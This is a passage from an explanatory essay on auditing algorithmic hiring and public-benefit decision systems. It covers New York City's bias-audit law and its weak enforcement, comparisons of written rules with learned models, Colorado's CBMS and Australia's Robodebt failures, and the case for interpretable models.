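Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which was more than Bommasani and colleagues would have expected if the decisions had been independent. They compared this with an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and co-authors sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

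The researchers then asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models. All 939 applicants with usable results got at least 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only for jobs connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

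The study can't rule out that some of these people were poor candidates for all the jobs they chose. But a group comparison would miss the problem even if they were good candidates, because the people who are repeatedly rejected don't have to share a race or sex.

### The audits that nobody publishes

The published audits may also show better results than the unpublished ones. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for work, with up to 30 minutes for each employer. The researchers then checked the results and contacted the employers. In all, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

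The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. They may not have used such software, or may have judged that human decisions carried more weight. Two employers can use the same model and have different legal duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Outsiders can't check this, so they can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer broke the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

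The published reports were strikingly positive, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed, without explanation, a report showing two ratios below 0.8.

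An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to publish it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and the published audit could become evidence in it.

### Enforcement and what the city did in 2026

For the first two years, employers had little reason to fear even the fine. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in December 2025, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their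 test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP.

The review covered only companies already known to have published audits, using a list drawn from work by university researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. It therefore could not show how many employers should have published an audit but hadn't.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes DCWP's response. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and conducted the HireVue audits with repeated results. DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review audits more closely and handle complaints better. But it declined to investigate all the possible violations,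 to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Applicants who never learn that software rejected them are unlikely to complain, so DCWP is likely to miss many violations.

New York City has become more active in 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. In October, the City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the Council also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.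 None of these measures adds a passing threshold to Local Law 144 or requires separate results for each job.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the developers of hiring systems and the employers that use them. It classifies software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk by default. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so the date may have changed.

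### Useful records or false assurance?

Supporters of mandatory audits can point out that almost none of this information was public before. The law made employers and vendors count every year how many people from each group their tools selected. More than half of the published audits disclosed unfavorable results, with at least one ratio below 0.8. The records also allowed outsiders to find mistakes, including some that DCWP had missed. The pymetrics study was much more detailed, but it depended on a company agreeing to share its data.

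Critics reply that a weak audit can be worse than none if people mistake it for proof that the software is fair. When the law took effect, news reports said that companies would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, although the published audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

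The critics are right about such claims. A Black applicant can't learn from a pooled ratio of 0.9 whether the model for a particular job is fair, as the pymetrics case shows, and nobody can learn anything from an audit of random scores. These are reasons not to treat the audits as certificates, but most of the faults are straightforward to fix. Employers could report results for each large job at the cut-off they use, along with the selection rate of applicants whose group is unknown. The city could keep every report in a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues propose, and require employers to file an audit before using a tool.

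Stricter rules could also lead employers to abandon software that is fairer than human recruiters. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs to comply. Nobody has to publish an audit of human recruiters, who may also discriminate. Kline and co-authors found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of the positions they tested. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10.6% for pymetrics, because Kline and co-authors changed names on invented applications, while the pymetrics study compared real applicants. A city would need to measure discrimination both with and without hiring software to know whether the software makes it better or worse.

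Audits that reveal more may also make companies less willing to cooperate. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage vendors from sharing data or asking applicants about their race. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a legal right to the data, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for large online platforms.

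## Are learned models harder to audit than written rules?

Critics of learned models argue that governments should use written rules for important decisions about people, because anyone can check a written rule. Suppose a city pays a rent grant to every household that meets five conditions:

1. The applicant lives in the city.
2. The household's monthly income is below $2,000.
3. Its savings are below $10,000.
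4. It includes at least one child under 18.
5. Nobody in it already receives a rent grant.

An auditor can read this test in a minute, find the law behind each condition and confirm that the program applies it. The conditions determine the outcome of every case in advance, and a rejected applicant can see which condition to dispute.

Suppose the city also uses a learned model to score each application for the risk that it contains false information, and investigates the applications with the highest scores. The model has 100 inputs and adds up the results of 500 decision trees. The trees contain thousands of branching points, which an algorithm chose because they reduced errors on past cases. No line of code gives the reason for a high score, and the auditor can't trace the branching points to a law because no legislator chose them.

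In *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines*, Berman gives a strong version of this argument, asking whether the police and security services could rely on a model and still respect the rule of law, even if the model were right 99% of the time. Berman argues that people need to know the rules to plan their lives, and that the law has to restrain officials from acting arbitrarily. A model that nobody can explain makes both harder. Its few errors will also be arbitrary in a sense, because it relies on correlations that may have nothing to do with causes.

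Berman still wants officials to use predictions where the law gives them broad discretion, and to avoid them where the law leaves little. The city could then keep its risk score for choosing whom to investigate, but would need written rules for deciding who gets the grant. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, makes a similar distinction for practical reasons. Simple rules suit many eligibility checks, while learned models are better at finding patterns, such as hidden signs of fraud.

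### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The owner may keep a system secret, people may lack the training to understand it, or the model may combine its inputs in ways that even an expert with full access can't follow.

Owners can keep written rules secret too. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2019) discusses two American court cases. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, although its developer refused to reveal how it weighed the factors. The court thought it was enough that the defendant could check the answers and criminal records behind the score. In Houston, a federal judge let teachers take their case to a jury after a school district used secret performance scores as grounds for dismissal. It isn't clear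 whether the Houston system used machine learning, but the legal question would be the same either way. A government can address this kind of secrecy by requiring disclosure in its contracts.

Lack of expertise also makes both kinds of system harder to audit. Most claimants can't read the code of a benefits program, and the agency that bought it may not understand it much better. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the CBMS* (2025) says that American states struggle to oversee the consulting firm Deloitte, which works on their benefits systems, because they lack its technical expertise. *Potential negative effects of artificial intelligence in Kazakhstan’s public sector* found that people already had to accept or work around the results of existing digital systems without clearly understanding them. Better training and independent experts would help with both.

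Only the model's own complexity is special to learned models. Coglianese and Lehr give the example of a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. An analyst can read any one tree, but that doesn't show how the whole forest reaches a prediction. Some learned models, such as a single small decision tree, are easy to read. And a rule-based system with thousands of interacting conditions can be too complex for its own programmers to follow.

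### Four tasks for an auditor

**Explaining one decision** is easier with the five-rule test. The city can tell an applicant that the household earned $2,150 and the limit is $2,000. For the risk score, LIME or SHAP can list influential inputs, but the list simplifies what the model did. The city could instead search for a small change to the inputs that would have lowered the score enough to avoid an investigation. The result would be true of the model, but there may be dozens of such changes, and the city would have to choose which to mention.

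**Proving a property for all inputs** is also much easier with the rules. For example, the auditor can show that an extra child never counts against an applicant, because only the fourth condition involves children and an extra child can only help a household meet it. The auditor can also test all 32 combinations of met and unmet conditions.

With the risk score, the number of children may affect hundreds of branching points in combination with other inputs. Even if all 100 inputs were simple yes-or-no answers, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Random tests give weaker evidence because they can miss rare failures. If the auditor adds a child to 3,000 randomly chosen applications and the score never rises, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would rise for fewer than about one in 1,000 similar applications.

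For some types of learned model, however, developers can require during training that an extra child never raises the score. Ordinary code has limits too, as Kroll (2018) points out in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine what every possible program will do. Programmers can avoid this problem by keeping a program simple enough to analyse, as with the five rules.

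**Measuring outcomes by group** is equally hard for both systems, because the auditor compares selection rates and needs the same number of people to detect a gap either way. Reading the rules doesn't reveal the gap, which depends on how many households in each group have low incomes, small savings and children. In Goyal and colleagues' simulations, seeing a learned model's internals didn't help much with this task either.

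Errors are easier to measure in the rules, because the law defines the right answer. A caseworker can take 200 applications, check the documents and work out who should have received a grant. The risk score is harder to check, because the city learns the truth only about the applicants it investigates, just as a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts.

Which system is easier to correct depends on the fault. If a programmer typed $1,000 instead of $2,000 as the income limit, correcting the number will change only the decisions about households with incomes between those amounts. Removing a bad pattern from the risk score may require retraining, which can alter thousands of other scores, so the auditor has to test the new model from scratch.

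But if both systems work as intended and still disadvantage one group, the developer of the risk score can retrain it with a penalty for the gap between groups, as in Kearns and colleagues' game between a learner and an auditor. The grant may have no single faulty condition to correct, so the city would have to write new conditions and perhaps change the law.

### Is opacity a failure of design and record-keeping?

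Kroll argues that no system is completely inscrutable, because an organisation that uses a system has decided it is good enough for some purpose, and an auditor can examine that decision. The auditor can ask who set the requirements, what alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know the system meets the requirements in practice.

For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed people are more likely to repay their loans. The pattern could be real, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower could easily exploit the model by dressing up. Kroll says a proper review should reject such a model. Reviewers can do this without tracing every calculation if they know which inputs the model uses and what it is for. Kroll compares such reviews with aviation, where engineers first state what must always be true, such as that a pilot's control moves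 the right part of the plane, and then design the system to guarantee it. In Kroll's view, an organisation that uses an inadequate system is guilty of malpractice and shouldn't be able to blame the technology.

The health algorithm supports this argument, because a reviewer could have questioned its use of cost as a measure of need without understanding its internals.

However, good records of the design would explain only why the city uses a risk score, not why a particular applicant's score was high. Kroll thinks people overrate individual explanations, because a system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer and people tend to trust answers from machines. That is a good reason to check the explanations, but the applicant still needs to know what to dispute. Kroll also acknowledges that learned models are generally hard to understand mechanically and that researchers haven't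 settled how to test them from the inside.

### What American law requires

Coglianese and Lehr argue that the complexity of learned models does not legally bar American governments from using them responsibly. They distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires the government to explain why. Neither requires a full account of how a decision came about. Courts don't examine everything in an official's mind, and Coglianese and Lehr see no reason for them to demand more of a model.

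When a model decides an individual's case, such as a claim for disability benefits, they think an agency can probably satisfy due process by explaining the model's goal and disclosing:

- the data it holds about the person, so that the person can correct mistakes
- how often the model is wrong on test cases
- evidence that the program ran correctly, such as a cryptographic proof

They compare the model to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a restaurant for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate and was used properly, but doesn't have to explain to the restaurant how thermometers work.

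They also cite a case in which Alaska challenged a federal decision to list a population of beluga whales as endangered. The decision relied on a statistical forecast. The court upheld the decision because independent scientists had reviewed the model, the agency had tested it thoroughly and Alaska had offered no better method. The court didn't ask why the model worked well.

A model can meet these requirements and still be biased, because the requirements don't include separate error rates for each group. Discrimination law may require more evidence, and Coglianese and Lehr leave aside the stricter tests that courts apply when a government action affects fundamental rights. They expect agencies to meet the accuracy requirement easily because learned models are often more accurate than people, but an agency would have to demonstrate this for its own model and claimants.

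### Rerunning the decisions

A learned model can also be easier to audit than a human official. An auditor can run 10,000 old applications through it, change one detail and run them again, while an official would get tired or notice the experiment. People also often can't accurately explain why they made a decision.

The United Nations University stresses that people can question and appeal against a flawed human judgement, while a biased algorithm may make millions of decisions a day, too quickly for ordinary appeals to keep up. But if every decision comes from the same program, an auditor who finds one mistake can find all the similar cases.

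An auditor can rerun a rule-based program too, so learned models have this advantage over people but not over written rules. Rerunning either one requires the owner to have kept the exact version of the program and its inputs. Kroll argues that engineers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that uses random numbers, and calls it malpractice not to do so when it matters. An agency that rents its model may be unable to rerun it, because the provider can withdraw the version that made the decisions.

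### Colorado's benefits system

In 2004, Colorado introduced the Colorado Benefits Management System, a single program for managing all of the state's public benefits. It applied written rules, so in principle an auditor could find every fault by reading them. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that programmers inevitably change rules when they turn them into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts can't review these changes.

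Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into CBMS, according to Citron. One rule denied health coverage to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that weren't in federal or state law. Someone who read only the law would have thought these patients were eligible.

Claimants and their lawyers noticed the delays and lost benefits almost immediately. NCLEJ, a legal organisation that represents people on low incomes, and other lawyers sued in August 2004, arguing that the system had launched too early. Late that year, they won a court order requiring the state to clear its backlog and give emergency help to people who had lost benefits because of the system. The parties settled in January 2008. That year, Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the federal government for errors in processing food assistance, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and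 Inequality (2026).

Errors continued for much longer. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) found that the system was using out-of-date financial information and the wrong deadlines for replies. Its 2025 report describes an eligible woman who went without health coverage while Deloitte took months to fix a fault.

An auditor could have found many of the wrong rules by preparing applications with known correct answers and running them through the system. An application from a cancer patient with savings, for example, would have exposed the false asset limit. The same test works for a learned model that makes eligibility decisions. When a test fails, a programmer can find and delete a wrong rule, but it is much harder to find and remove a wrong pattern spread across 500 trees.

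### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was far simpler than CBMS. To recover overpaid benefits, the Australian government compared the incomes people had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods. The scheme spread these totals evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight to someone with no income, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming, then loses the job and claims for the other half. Averaging changes the result as follows:

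| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $600 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due by the scheme's calculation | Not claimed | $150 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The scheme would demand $5,850 from this person, who reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. The errors therefore affected people with irregular incomes, and an auditor who compared them with people in steady work would have found the problem quickly.

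The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (ifa, *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*). It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022, concluded that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

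Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* summarises the inquiry as finding that the Robodebt scheme was known from the start to conflict with social security law. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about this. The scheme ended only after more than four years, when a case reached the Federal Court, which ruled it unlawful in 2019.

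Readable rules still have some value. Anyone with a person's payslips could prove by simple arithmetic that a Robodebt debt was wrong, while a claimant flagged by a complex model might have had nothing as definite to show a court. But Robodebt and CBMS show that harmful written rules can stay in use for years, either because nobody compares the code with the law or because officials ignore the people who do. With pymetrics' learned models, pooling the results had hidden the gaps, so complexity wasn't the main obstacle there either.

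### Should governments use only models that people can read?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should avoid the choice between written rules and opaque models by training models that people can read from the start. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that was always right would be the model itself.

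One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules that an algorithm learned from the COMPAS data. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses far more information.

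An auditor can see at once that the list treats a 19-year-old man with no record as a risk but not a 19-year-old woman with no record. Finding such a difference in a complex model could take many queries. The auditor still has to compare error rates by race for a readable model, which can inherit bias from police records just as a complex one can.

The main dispute is over accuracy. Rudin says that complex models usually have little or no advantage when the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age and income. Coglianese and Lehr emphasise that flexible models can be extremely accurate, and cite researchers who say that good predictions often require giving up some interpretability. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, accepts that interpretable models may be less accurate but would generally prefer them anyway.

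Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. If a readable model is wrong one percentage point more often, a city that makes 100,000 decisions will make 1,000 more mistakes. Some of those mistakes will harm the people the readable model was meant to protect. Before choosing, the city can measure this loss by training both kinds of model and testing them on the same cases. The loss may be small, since the most accurate settings in two of Godinot and colleagues' three datasets had fairly low capacity.

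Rudin's proposal is harder to follow for photographs, speech and text. A single pixel has no useful meaning, so a short list of rules about pixels wouldn't recognise a face or a collapsed lung. Concept bottleneck models offer a partial solution, but they require people to label the concepts.

Another objection is that people can exploit a readable model. If claimants learn that the city investigates anyone who reports savings of exactly zero, dishonest ones will report $50. De Laat therefore recommends full disclosure to oversight bodies but not normally to the public. An auditor could read the model in confidence, though claimants would then have to trust the auditor.

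Rudin suggests that governments could ban opaque models for some important decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder rule would require anyone who sells an opaque model to report how accurate a readable one would be. The milder rule seems easier to enforce, because a regulator wouldn't have to prove that a readable alternative exists. It would also show buyers how much accuracy, if any, they gain from the opaque model. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many decision systems already use simpler models, such as decision trees.

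### What language models add

Language models make most of these tasks harder. The risk score has 100 fixed inputs, but a language model can read a free-text letter. If its vocabulary has 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 such pieces. An auditor can't list every way an applicant might mention a child, and so can't prove that an extra child never counts against anyone. The model can write out a reason for each decision, but in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests the written reasoning did not reveal the effect of names.

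A model's answers to the same input can also vary. If a model approves the same application 70% of the time, two runs will disagree 42% of the time. A rejection may then have no better explanation than chance. An auditor can still measure a gap between groups by averaging over many runs, but this takes more queries.

Some agencies already want to use AI in place of written rules. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, quotes one American state agency's claim that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". If a system learned its rules from past decisions, it may also have learned past mistakes. A system trained on Colorado's decisions, for example, could have learned to refuse cancer patients who had savings.

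A city can avoid some of these problems by dividing the work. A language model could read an applicant's payslips and report the household's monthly income, and an ordinary program could compare that figure with the $2,000 limit. Staff could check the figure against the payslips, and the applicant could dispute it. The auditor would still have to test whether the model misreads some groups' documents more often than others', but the rule that decides who gets the grant would remain readable.
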